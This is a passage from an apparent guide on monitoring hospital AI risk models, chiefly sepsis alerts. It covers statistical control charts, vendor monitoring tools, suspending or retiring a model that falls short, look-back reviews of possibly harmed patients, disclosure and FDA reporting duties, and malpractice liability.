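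A more sensible limit is three correct alerts or fewer. This gives a false alarm in about 3% of normal months. On average, it takes nearly eight months to detect a fall to 15%, and two or three months to detect a fall to 10%. The small hospital can therefore catch a collapse fairly soon, but it could miss a moderate decline for most of a year.

The hospital can do somewhat better with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small monthly shortfalls. At a PPV of 20% the hospital expects eight correct alerts a month, and at 15% it expects six. Each month it subtracts the actual number from seven and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. A month with five correct alerts therefore adds two, and a month with nine subtracts two. If the hospital investigates when the total reaches six, it will have a false alarm about once every three years, roughly as often as with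 the simple limit, but it will detect a fall to 15% in less than six months on average.

A small hospital should not copy these limits from a larger one. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, stress that a hospital's volume and baseline rate strongly affect the results of such charts. They build each chart for a single hospital, with a chosen probability of false alarm.

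Ten small hospitals with the same model, threshold and outcome label could pool their data to get 400 alerts a month. This would help them detect a problem they share, such as a bad update. But if PPV falls to 15% at only one of them, the pooled figure drops from 20% to 19.5%, which nobody would notice.

The daily signals are more useful to a small hospital, because a missing laboratory feed is as obvious there as in a large one. A small hospital can also review every alert by hand. Reviewing 40 charts a month at 15 minutes each takes ten hours and gives the hospital better outcome data than most large systems get from billing codes.

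### Late and miscoded outcomes

Suppose sepsis diagnoses take up to two weeks to reach the records, and analysts calculate January's PPV on February 1, counting every patient without a recorded diagnosis as not septic. If a quarter of the 80 true cases have not been recorded yet, the measured PPV falls to 15%, the same decline the chart is meant to detect. The analysts should wait a fixed period after each month ends, perhaps two weeks, before calculating that month's PPV. That adds two weeks to each detection time above.

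Waiting does not correct wrong billing codes. *MLHOps* points out that if hospitals derive sepsis labels from such codes, many of the patients they count as septic will not have had sepsis. A new coding policy can also change the measured PPV overnight, even if the patients and the model stay the same.

The usual way to check the computer's labels is to have clinicians read a sample of patients' charts without seeing the model's scores. Reviewing a random sample of 100 flagged patients takes about 25 hours and estimates PPV to within about 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise for a monthly monitoring chart, but it can show whether the labels are badly wrong.

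Missed cases are harder to sample. If the hypothetical hospital has 3,000 unflagged stays a month, 53 of them with sepsis, a random 100 would include about two cases. Reviewers should oversample patients who received antibiotics or went to intensive care, then weight the results to correct for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues for statistical tests that need few labeled cases and have known error rates, because current monitoring is mostly manual and sporadic.

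### Alerts that change the outcome

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines how prevented events distort monitoring, using a readmission model as an example. Clinicians arrange early follow-up appointments for patients the model flags as high risk. These appointments prevent some readmissions, which makes the measured PPV too low and the negative predictive value too high. A control chart could therefore trigger an alarm because staff had become better at preventing readmissions.

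The easiest remedy is to compare live results with those from the silent trial. But the comparison becomes less informative every month, because patients and treatments change too. After two years, the hospital can't tell how much of a decline in the model's measured performance comes from clinicians preventing the events it predicted and how much comes from those changes.

Analysts can also try to model treatment to estimate how many flagged patients would have been readmitted without the follow-up appointment. They use data from flagged patients who did not get one, giving more weight to those who resemble the patients who did. This method fails if nearly every flagged patient gets an appointment, since too few patients are left for comparison. It can also mislead if clinicians chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the record.

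Withholding some alerts at random avoids both difficulties. If the hospital withholds a random 10% of alerts, the patients whose alerts are withheld differ only by chance from those whose alerts are sent, and their outcomes show how accurate the score is when no alert is sent.

Withholding alerts deprives some patients of a warning that could have helped them. If each alert at the hypothetical hospital cut the chance of an escalation of care by ten percentage points, about the reduction at Stanford's threshold, withholding 40 alerts a month would lead to about four additional escalations a month. The hospital would learn little from this, because a chart based on 40 patients a month would be as imprecise as the small hospital's.

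Routine monitoring doesn't justify withholding an alert that probably works. Withholding is easier to defend for a limited time when clinicians are genuinely unsure whether the alert helps, or when staff can't respond to every alert and a lottery is as fair as any other way of choosing. Even then, an ethics committee should approve the plan, all patients should continue to receive ordinary care, and the hospital should set a date and a level of harm at which the withholding stops. Hospitals can instead compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who are nearly as sick and never trigger an alert. This comparison doesn't require withholding any alerts, but it provides no information about patients with very high scores.

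The choice of measure also affects how quickly the hospital finds a problem. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that changes in AUROC are easy to interpret but slow to appear. The most sensitive of the three criteria they consider is whether predicted risks are too extreme for any group of patients, but an alarm on this criterion may mean only that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

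### Programs that hospitals have described

None of the people Owens and colleagues interviewed described a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic centers. They knew that models deteriorate, but their institutions rewarded new projects over upkeep. The researchers also suggest that some ignorance is strategic, because an institution may escape blame for a harm it never knew about.

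Some health systems have since published how they monitor their models. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. It covers whether the software is running properly, remains accurate and still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do.

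Duke Health has added an AI flag to its form for reporting safety incidents, according to Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) in *AI Safety in Health Systems*. When an incident is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a member of the AI governance team join the usual investigation. A dashboard shows leaders the number and severity of incidents for each model. Incident reports can reveal problems that accuracy measures don't cover, such as an alert that goes to the wrong ward. But staff have to recognize that a model was involved, which is hard when the model failed to send an alert.

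The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had a panel rate possible measures from 1 to 9. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, a measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility. UCSF piloted this process on software that drafts clinical notes. Scoring feasibility is sensible because a hospital that chooses 30 ideal measures will probably calculate few of them.

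UW Health in Wisconsin requires a test on its own live data before it adopts a vendor's model. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* lists the alarm rate and the number of workups per detected case among the measures. UW Health has also published a finding from routine monitoring, although it concerns note-drafting software rather than a risk score. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, report that the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Weekly reviews caught the decline, and staff redesigned the template and retrained users.

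Hospitals have published far less about cost. Wang and Wang found no estimate that another hospital could use to set its own budget, and they cite a review in which only 57% of 117 economic evaluations of AI reported operating costs. Most of the expense is probably staff time. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are a challenge for health systems with few resources, so a small hospital should not expect to copy Stanford's program.

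### Monitoring tools from vendors

A hospital can't assume the vendor is monitoring the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Epic released seismometer, a free, open-source monitoring tool, in May 2024. According to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024), Epic says the software automates collecting and mapping data, the slowest part of validation. The hospital supplies one table of predictions and another of outcomes and treatments. Epic's *User Guide* explains that the tool then plots sensitivity, PPV and calibration, warns of possible gaps in the data, and compares results between groups of patients. It can also show how long before an event the score rose.

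On the usual calibration plot, with observed rates on the vertical axis, points above the diagonal mean that the model predicts too few cases. The guide instead describes them as a sign that the model predicts too many.

The tool's fairness check can also flag small groups by chance. With the 25% threshold that Epic gives as an example, the check flags any group whose result is more than 1.25 times or less than 0.8 times that of the largest group. If sensitivity is 60% in the largest group, the acceptable range is 48% to 75%. A group with ten septic patients would fall outside that range about a third of the time even if the model worked equally well for it. The guide does say that a flagged difference is not necessarily a problem.

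Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* reports that some people objected that Epic had a conflict of interest in supplying a tool to judge its own models. Corey Miller, an Epic vice president, replied that the tool is independent of Epic's other code and works equally well with other developers' models. The health systems Duke and UW Health planned to study its use.

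Publishing the code largely removes doubt about the arithmetic, because anyone can check it. But the vendor's conflict of interest can still affect choices made before the calculation. Accurate software could have produced an AUROC of either 0.87 or 0.47 for Epic's first model at Michigan, depending on which scores it counted. A vendor has an interest in suggesting the settings that produce the higher figure.

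The hospital should therefore decide for itself which outcome label to use and which scores to count, and recalculate the main results from its own score logs at least once a year. It should be more skeptical of a dashboard that the vendor runs on its own servers if the hospital can't see how the vendor defined a case. The dashboard can still give a useful warning, since the vendor may notice a bad update at other hospitals first.

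### Owners, reviews and limits

IHI describes organizations that share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. This division is sensible, but one of the three, preferably the clinical lead, should be accountable for the final decision and have the authority to switch the alert off. DiMe Society, a digital medicine organization, likewise recommends a named "model steward". A vendor's model still needs a technical owner inside the hospital, and Joyce and colleagues report that some health systems give this role to someone in IT. They also recommend having a separate governance team check the work of the people who deployed the model, and assigning a new owner whenever one leaves.

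Software should check the daily signals and notify the technical owner of any breach. The owners should look at all the charts every week for the first three months and monthly after that. Sensitivity, calibration and subgroup results can wait for a quarterly meeting. An administrative model with little effect on treatment needs less monitoring. Analysts should repeat the full local validation once a year and after any update or major change in care.

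No study has established which limits are best. The ones below are starting points for the hypothetical hospital.

| Signal | Open an inquiry | Suspend the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An important input is missing twice as often as usual | The feed has failed and IT can't restore it that day |
| Model version | Any unannounced change | The scores also look abnormal |
| Number of alerts | A day outside the normal range, in either direction | Staff can't respond to them all |
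| PPV | One month below 16% | One month below 14%, or two in a row below 16%, without a harmless explanation |
| Sensitivity | Three-month result below 55% | The model catches fewer cases than a free score with the same number of alerts |
| Subgroups | A gap larger than chance would explain | The model misses most cases in a group and nurses can't screen those patients by hand |
| Incidents | Any near miss that may involve the score | A death or serious injury that a faulty score may have contributed to, if the fault could recur |

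A low PPV should not switch the alert off automatically. The owners should first check whether sepsis has become rarer, the coding has changed, or staff are preventing more events. They should have a week or two for this, because an open-ended inquiry leaves a failing alert in use. A broken feed or a dangerous fault leaves no time for this check, so someone on duty at night and on weekends must also have the authority to suspend the alert.

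## What to do when the model is found to fall short

Suppose a hospital treats 600 patients with sepsis in six months. At its previous rate of 60%, the hospital's sepsis model would have flagged 360 of them, but it flagged only 270 (45%), so about 90 more patients than expected went unflagged. Once the decline crosses an alarm limit, the model's owners have to confirm it, protect current patients, decide what to do with the model, and find out whether anyone was harmed.

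### Confirming that the decline is real

Chance is unlikely to explain the decline, because with 600 cases the margin of error is about four percentage points. A fault in the data or a change in the outcome label could still explain it, and the owners can start checking for both the same day.

Hospital staff can take a few dozen septic patients whom the model did not flag and compare the inputs in the score log with the values in the patient record. If the record contains a lactate result that never reached the model, the feed is broken. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting this kind of technical error, which can follow a change in data standards, is sometimes enough to restore performance.

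The owners should then recalculate sensitivity under a second definition of sepsis and have clinicians read some of the charts. If doctors have started taking cultures from patients with milder infections, the label now includes cases that are harder to find. Measured sensitivity falls even though the model still catches the same kinds of patients as before.

A free score such as NEWS provides another check. If its sensitivity for the same patients has also fallen by about 15 points, the patients or the label have probably changed, although a broken feed for vital signs would also affect both scores. If its sensitivity has held steady, the problem is more likely to be in the vendor's model or in inputs that only that model uses.

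The wrong repair can make the model worse. If the vendor retrains it while the lactate feed is down, the model learns to give lactate too little weight. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the precise cause before choosing a repair. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes retraining as an option after that investigation rather than an automatic response.

### Containing the problem

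The hospital should protect patients while the inquiry continues. Lowering the alert threshold can restore sensitivity if the model has simply become less accurate. Suppose the alert produced 1,440 false alarms over the six months, or eight a day. Flagging 360 septic patients again might raise that to 2,400, or 13 a day. A lower threshold helps little when a data feed has failed, because patients with missing results may score far below any usable threshold.

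Silencing repeat alerts reduces the workload but does not help patients the model never flags. If performance has declined in only one part of the hospital, such as intensive care, the owners can switch the alert off there and keep it elsewhere.

The hospital can also change who receives the alerts. Bjarnason's *AI in healthcare* cites a STAT report on a health system where Epic's sepsis tool gave about 30 false alarms for each true one. The health system kept the tool but sent its alerts to a dedicated monitoring team, which told the other teams when a patient might be developing sepsis. Bjarnason thinks this change made an unusable tool useful. The score was no more accurate, but its false alarms no longer interrupted staff on the wards.

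Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 without waiting for proof that the model had become less accurate. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, told Piatek that nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that hospitals using AI alerts have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly. Their study did not measure how the pause affected patients.

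Whatever the hospital chooses, it has to tell the staff who receive the alerts by the end of that day. A nurse who doesn't know the alert is off may take its absence as a sign that the patient is safe. British general practices got a clear notice in 2016, when the software company TPP disabled a faulty heart risk calculator in its record system. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that doctors who opened the calculator saw a message that it was "disabled until further notice" and directions to a working online version.

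### Keeping a weak model or removing it

The hospital should compare the weakened model with whatever would replace it, whether that is another score, nurses' screening or nothing. Suppose that for 100 of the 270 septic patients the model flagged, the alert came before any clinician had acted. Staff responded to 1,710 alerts in total, or about 17 for each early warning. At ten minutes a check, each early warning took nearly three hours of staff time. Many hospitals would accept that while a repair is under way.

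If NEWS would have given 80 early warnings for the same number of alerts, the hospital would lose about 20 early warnings every six months by switching to it, and all 100 by switching the model off without a replacement. The loss could be greater if nurses stopped screening every patient when the hospital introduced the alert, so the hospital should restart that screening before removing the alert.

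Some evidence suggests that removing an alert can lead to deaths. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI-powered alert that called the rapid response team automatically. The automatic calls were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more team activations. This association does not prove that the alert prevented deaths, but a hospital with such a system should arrange another way to call the team before switching the alert off.

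Some alerts already have little influence on what staff do. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The article attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. The hospital should still check what staff did after alerts before it decides that removing them would make little difference.

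False alarms can also lead to the wrong treatment. An account in the AI Incident Database describes a nurse, Hart, whose charge nurse told him to give a woman intravenous fluids because of an AI sepsis alert. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, fearing that her failing kidneys could not handle the fluid and that it could end up in her lungs. A physician ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. A hospital that keeps a weak alert should use it to prompt an examination, not to trigger treatment by protocol.

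### Repair, replacement and retirement

The hospital should write down the conditions for bringing a suspended alert back on the day it suspends it, before anyone has a repaired version to defend. Reasonable conditions would be:

- The owners know why performance fell, and the explanation fits the hospital's own data.
- The repaired version passes the original local validation, using patients treated since the problem began.
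- It runs silently long enough to show that its inputs arrive and its alert count is normal.
- The committee records the new version and threshold, who approved them, and how to return to the previous version.
- The owners return to the weekly chart reviews that follow a first launch.

*PRIME 2.0* likewise calls for repeating every pre-deployment test after any change to a model. How long this takes depends on the repair. If only a data feed was broken, replaying stored data and running the model silently for two weeks may be enough. If the vendor has retrained the model, the owners need about 400 septic patients to measure sensitivity well, and this hospital would take four months to see that many. The conditions should therefore include a date after which the hospital looks for a replacement.

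The best-documented replacement is the switch from version 1 to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The health systems changed only which version triggered the alerts. They also kept version 1 running silently, which gives a hospital a basis for going back if the new version underperforms.

At Michigan, one of the four, version 1 was still triggering alerts until the switch in late 2024, more than three years after Michigan's own researchers had published the model's AUROC of 0.63. The alerts must have resumed after the 2020 pause. Three years is a long time to keep a model with that record, even though the hospital depended on the alerts for clinical care and Epic had no replacement until 2022.

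STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors at other hospitals ignored them or the hospitals turned them off. Hospitals now have more alternatives, including a sepsis device from Bayesian Health that the FDA cleared in May 2026, but they still need to test a cleared device locally.

Hospitals also retire models that still work. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports two retirements at UW Health, neither for poor performance. One model predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra physician. As patient numbers grew, the hospital added regular staff and no longer needed the prediction. UW Health records such retirements separately from removals for errors. This distinction is useful because only removals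 for errors raise the question of whether past patients were harmed. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, describes health systems dropping tools because patients ignored them or Epic had made them redundant.

### Finding the patients who may have been harmed

In a look-back review, clinicians re-examine the care of patients whom a fault may have affected. Faults in TPP's QRISK2 calculator, which the company disabled, led to a very large review. Doctors use QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and decide whether to offer statins. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP's software had left out some clinical codes and mistranslated others. The errors could go back to 2009, and they affected about 100 patients at each of 2,600 practices.

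Pulse reports that TPP recalculated the scores with the corrected tool and gave doctors lists of four groups of patients to review first. According to TPP, most score changes were too small to alter treatment, so doctors could do most of the review from records and would need to see only a "handful" of patients whose corrected score crossed a treatment threshold. The British regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk low and advised patients to keep taking their medicines in the meantime.

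The hospital in the example can use the same method. The model failed to flag 330 of its 600 septic patients, but it would have missed about 240 even at its usual sensitivity. If the fault was a broken feed, analysts can rerun the model with the missing data and identify the roughly 90 patients it should have flagged. If clinicians started treatment in time for two thirds of those patients, about 30 charts need a full review.

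| | With corrected scores | Without corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged septic patients to consider | 90 | 330 |
| Clinicians had already acted (two thirds) | 60 | 220 |
| Charts for full review | 30 | 110 |

The right-hand column applies when the hospital can't produce corrected scores, for instance because the patients changed and the model never worked well for the new ones. In that case, nobody can tell which 90 of the 330 patients the model would have flagged at its old level of performance. The 90 is also a net figure, so if the fault raised some scores and lowered others, more than 90 patients may have lost an alert.

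NHS England's *National Patient Recall Framework* (2022) provides a good template for the review, though it does not mention AI. A senior executive sponsors the work and names one person to run it. The team writes down which patients are in scope and how reviewers will judge each case, and tracks every patient in a database. The framework warns against including patients unnecessarily, because a recall is stressful. It also requires reviewers to judge care by the standard practice of the time.

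Many outcome labels for sepsis miss patients whom nobody treated, so the hospital should also add to the list any patients who died or went to intensive care with signs of infection but were not flagged by the model. Two clinicians should read each chart and, before learning how the patient fared, decide when treatment should have started, because knowing that a patient died makes earlier signs look more obvious than they were.

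### A missed alert and a wrong treatment

When a false alert leads to treatment, the hospital has done something to the patient that it otherwise would not have. If Hart had given the fluids and his patient's lungs had filled with fluid, her chart would have shown both the order and the injury. A look-back for these errors starts with patients who did not have sepsis but were flagged for it and then given fluids or antibiotics.

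When the model misses an alert, the patient still receives the care that nurses and doctors provide without it. But if the hospital dropped manual screening because it had bought the model, the missed alert may have left patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. A missed alert caused harm only if treatment came late, an alert would have led to earlier treatment, and the delay worsened the outcome. Reviewers can often establish the delay from the chart, but they can only estimate whether staff would have responded to an alert, since staff ignore many of them.

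A patient with a wrong QRISK2 score could still start taking a statin after the error was found. But by the time a hospital reviews past sepsis cases, most of the patients have recovered or died, so the review can rarely improve their treatment, although some survivors may need follow-up care. Its main purposes are to give patients and families an honest account and to prevent similar cases.

### When the hospital has to tell patients

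If a patient's treatment started on time, a missed alert did them no harm, and the hospital has little reason to contact them individually. The hospital should disclose a delay when the review finds that it probably contributed to serious injury or death. The Department of Veterans Affairs applies a similar standard in its own hospitals. According to its inspector general, VA OIG, facility leaders must formally inform the patient, or the patient's representative, when an adverse event during care has led to death or serious injury or can reasonably be expected to.

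Cases between these two are harder, such as a six-hour delay followed by a full recovery. Telling the patient is the better default, because the patient may have questions that can't be answered from the chart, and a hospital that hides a known delay will look dishonest if the delay comes out later. Hospitals still need judgment even when they have written rules. VA OIG's *Institutional Disclosure Policy Requirements Should Be Clarified* found the department's policy unclear and its hospitals inconsistent in applying it.

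Most hospitals have less guidance for faults that affect many patients at once. Infection Control Today's *VA's Adverse Medical Events Disclosure Policy Lauded* describes an article which found that hospitals' disclosure policies seldom cover large-scale events and named the Department of Veterans Affairs as a notable exception. The department's policy, the Veterans Health Administration's *Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* (2012), since replaced, treated large-scale disclosure as a separate category. A hospital that runs one model on every inpatient should set its own rule for large-scale disclosure before a fault occurs.

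In the United States, the legal duty to tell patients depends largely on state law. In England, health care providers have a statutory duty of candour, a requirement to be open with patients when things go wrong. Under NHS England's framework, they should tell patients about a recall as soon as they can, apologize where appropriate, name a contact person and follow up with a letter in simple language. An American hospital can follow the same steps. It should explain that the alert failed, when treatment started, when it should have started, and what reviewers think the delay changed. It should not blame the software for a decision that clinicians could have made without it.

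### Who else has to be told

If the model is a medical device, as the FDA considers sepsis alerts to be, the hospital has reporting deadlines. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives a hospital ten work days to report a suspected device-related death to both the agency and the manufacturer. The hospital must also report a serious injury within ten work days, to the manufacturer if known and otherwise to the FDA.

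The standard for reporting is low. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires only that the device may have been a factor in the event, including through failure, inadequate design or user error. The ten-day reporting period starts when the hospital's medical personnel learn of the event. In a look-back, that can be the day a reviewer reads the chart, weeks before the safety committee meets.

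If a broken data feed suppresses an alert, treatment comes late and the patient dies, the death appears to be reportable. It is less clear whether a hospital must report every fatal case that a model with 60% sensitivity misses in normal operation. The definition is broad enough that it could be read to require this, but it seems reasonable to report only cases where an alert could plausibly have changed the patient's care.

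A hospital does not have to report the fall from 60% to 45% by itself. The FDA states that hospitals are not required to report malfunctions, even those likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals may report them voluntarily through MedWatch, the agency's safety reporting program. Manufacturers must report such malfunctions, and the regulation's definition of a malfunction includes a failure to perform as claimed in the labeling.

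A written complaint to the vendor is worth sending even when the contract doesn't require one, because the FDA counts any communication alleging a problem with a device's performance as a complaint, and the manufacturer must evaluate whether it has to report the problem. But a vendor that doesn't consider its product a device may not treat the letter as a complaint under FDA rules.

| Who | What the hospital tells them | Duty |
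|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who receive the alert | What has changed and what to use instead, the same day | No specific federal reporting rule |
| Hospital safety committee | The decline, the response and the look-back results | Hospital policy, as part of the quality program Medicare requires |
| Vendor | The evidence of the decline | Contract; federal rule for device-related deaths and serious injuries |
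| FDA | A death that a device may have contributed to | Federal rule, within ten work days |
| FDA | A malfunction without a death or serious injury | Voluntary |
| Patient safety organizations and ECRI | Errors and near misses | Voluntary |
| Other hospitals using the model | The local results | None, unless a contract creates one |

The hospital has no duty to report to the FDA if the score is not a device, which may be the case for a readmission score. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that no central reporting is required when faulty AI leads to poor care. State rules on serious adverse events may still apply to a patient's injury.

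Hospitals can voluntarily report a model's faults to outside safety organizations. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend sending confidential, blinded reports to bodies such as patient safety organizations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. These organizations collect and analyze reports from many hospitals. In August 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit safety organization, opened its problem-reporting network to errors involving AI. It investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a risk. Reporting to ECRI is probably a hospital's best way to alert the vendor's other customers quickly, short of publishing its own results.

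ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had encountered one. The survey covered all kinds of AI, most often note-taking software, but that level of uncertainty suggests that voluntary reports will miss many faults.

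### When another hospital publishes a failure

A hospital may learn of a problem from a journal before its own charts show anything. The University of Michigan's 2021 results were a warning to every hospital using version 1 of Epic's model. Ostermayer and colleagues added another in 2024, concluding that a random alert would have had specificity and negative predictive value similar to the model's in Houston's county emergency departments.

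A hospital should treat a finding that a model underperforms elsewhere as a warning about its own. Within a week, it can check whether it runs the same model and version and ask the vendor for a written response. Its analysts can then use stored scores to test the model. The hospital in the example sees 600 septic patients every six months, so with six months of existing records it could measure the model's sensitivity to within four percentage points.

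A hospital may still keep the model after testing it locally, perhaps because it has no better replacement ready or because the model works well for its own patients. That decision is defensible if the hospital records the local results, adds safeguards where the model is weak, and sets a date to review the model again. A hospital that reads the study and does none of this is relying on figures it has good reason to doubt, and an injured patient's lawyer can cite the study as evidence that the hospital was warned. If no analyst is free to run the test, the hospital can at least have nurses screen every patient for sepsis until the test is done.

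## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Mrs. Hale, an invented patient, is 62 and recovering from bowel surgery. At 2 a.m. her nurse records a temperature of 38.6°C, a heart rate of 118, 24 breaths a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 98. She has sepsis and should have antibiotics by 3 a.m., but she gets them at 9 a.m. and dies four days later. The hospital's sepsis prediction model never triggers an alert. The hospital had not tested it on its own patients, although a study published two years earlier had reported that the model missed most septic patients elsewhere.

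Her family can sue the clinicians, the hospital, the vendor or all three, mostly under state law, which varies. To win a negligence claim, they must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her death and their losses. They must show that their case is "more likely than not" true. No reported American decision appears to have applied these rules to a risk score that missed a patient, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other equipment and software.

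### The nurse and the physician

In a malpractice claim, the standard of care is roughly what a competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. Expert witnesses usually have to establish this standard. If Mrs. Hale's oxygen level and alertness were normal, her 2 a.m. readings add up to 7 on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), the threshold for an emergency response. A nurse who recorded those readings and called nobody probably breached the standard. A physician who heard them and decided to wait until morning probably did too, unless an expert can give a good reason for waiting. A physician who was never called has a much better defense.

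The lack of an alert is a weak excuse for either of them. At Michigan, sepsis was only slightly less common in stays that Epic's first model did not flag than in stays overall, so the lack of an alert from a model like that should barely reduce anyone's suspicion of sepsis. The excuse is stronger if the hospital had told its nurses to stop screening by hand and wait for the alert. A nurse who followed that policy may have acted reasonably, since few experts would expect a ward nurse to have read a validation study. The policy then becomes evidence against the hospital.

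Malpractice law generally protects clinicians who give standard care, whatever the software recommends. That could change if acting on alerts becomes part of ordinary sepsis care. HIT Consultant notes that courts have not settled whether a health care organization must act on every AI alert.

### The hospital's responsibility for its staff

An employer is liable for the negligence of employees in the course of their work. Hospitals employ most of their nurses, so if Mrs. Hale's nurse was negligent and the delay caused her death, the hospital pays even if its managers did nothing wrong.

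Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, which complicates the claim. The family may then argue apparent authority, meaning that the hospital presented the physician as its own and the patient relied on that. In *Popovich v. Allina Health System* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed such a claim over emergency department contractors.

Neither route requires the family to prove anything about the model. A lawyer with a chart full of abnormal vital signs may see no reason to hire a statistician, which is probably one reason courts have decided so few cases about risk scores.

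### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital can also be liable for its own failures under a theory called corporate negligence, which many states accept in some form. Accounts of the theory usually start with *Darling*, the 1965 Illinois case about the football player's leg. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four duties: to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment, to select and retain competent physicians, to oversee everyone who practices medicine in the hospital, and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. The patient must also show that the hospital knew or should have known of the problem.

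Mrs. Hale's family could argue that the hospital breached the first and last of these duties. The hospital ran a warning system without checking that it worked and had no policy requiring anyone to check. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review of medico-legal issues, similarly concludes that institutional responsibility may be central when a local deployment lacks validation, training, staffing or monitoring.

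Two older cases support the argument. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), a Wisconsin hospital had appointed a surgeon without properly checking his record, which would have raised serious doubts about his competence. The state supreme court held the hospital responsible for what a reasonable inquiry would have found. A published study of the sepsis model is easier to find than a surgeon's history at other hospitals. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), a patient suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen during surgery at a hospital that had not supplied a carbon dioxide monitor, which could have warned the staff. The District of Columbia's highest court upheld a verdict against the hospital, although such monitors were not yet universal.

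A hospital's best precedent may be *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about defective jaw implants. The New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a product its surgeon had selected. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the implants, for example by reviewing the medical literature or following its own patients. The judges worried that such a duty could be expensive and add little safety, because the FDA had far more data than any hospital.

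This reasoning fits a sepsis model less well, because the model's accuracy varies widely between hospitals, the FDA may never have reviewed it, and a large hospital can test it within months. A hospital with 25 beds could make the *Parker* argument more convincingly, although even its staff could have read the study and kept nurses screening by hand. The family could use voluntary guidance on local testing to help show what careful hospitals do.

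### The vendor

Many states cap some of the damages that patients can recover from health care providers, but product makers usually have no such protection. This gives a patient's family a financial reason to add the vendor to the suit. The family can claim that the vendor was negligent, or rely on strict product liability, under which a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution.

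*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, describes two grounds for negligence that would fit a sepsis model. A developer may be negligent if it failed to validate its model rigorously on appropriate data. It may also be liable if it didn't warn users about known limits, such as types of patients on whom the model hadn't been validated. Mrs. Hale's family would want to know whether the vendor told its customers about the published study and what complaints other hospitals had made.

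Strict liability usually requires a product, and courts have often treated clinical software as a service or as information for a professional. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk score judges used in pretrial release decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. One reason was that nobody distributed the score commercially, but vendors do sell sepsis scores. The court also regarded the score as neither tangible nor comparable to tangible goods, which would help a vendor. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Courts could reasonably draw a similar line between a sepsis model's faulty design and a clinician's disagreement with its advice.

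If the model counts as a product, the family still has to prove it was defective. Missing one patient is not enough to prove that, because every sepsis model misses some. In many states, the family would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If the vendor already sold a better version that would have flagged Mrs. Hale, that would be good evidence.

The vendor will reply that trained clinicians decided how to use its software's output in caring for the patient. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device usually satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the clinician, who then decides what is right for the patient. This defense does little for a vendor that hid its model's weaknesses, since the clinicians never received the warning. The doctrine also fits wrong recommendations better than missed alerts, because a physician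 can reject a bad recommendation, while Mrs. Hale's nurse had no output to evaluate. The vendor can answer that nurses examine patients whether or not they receive an alert.

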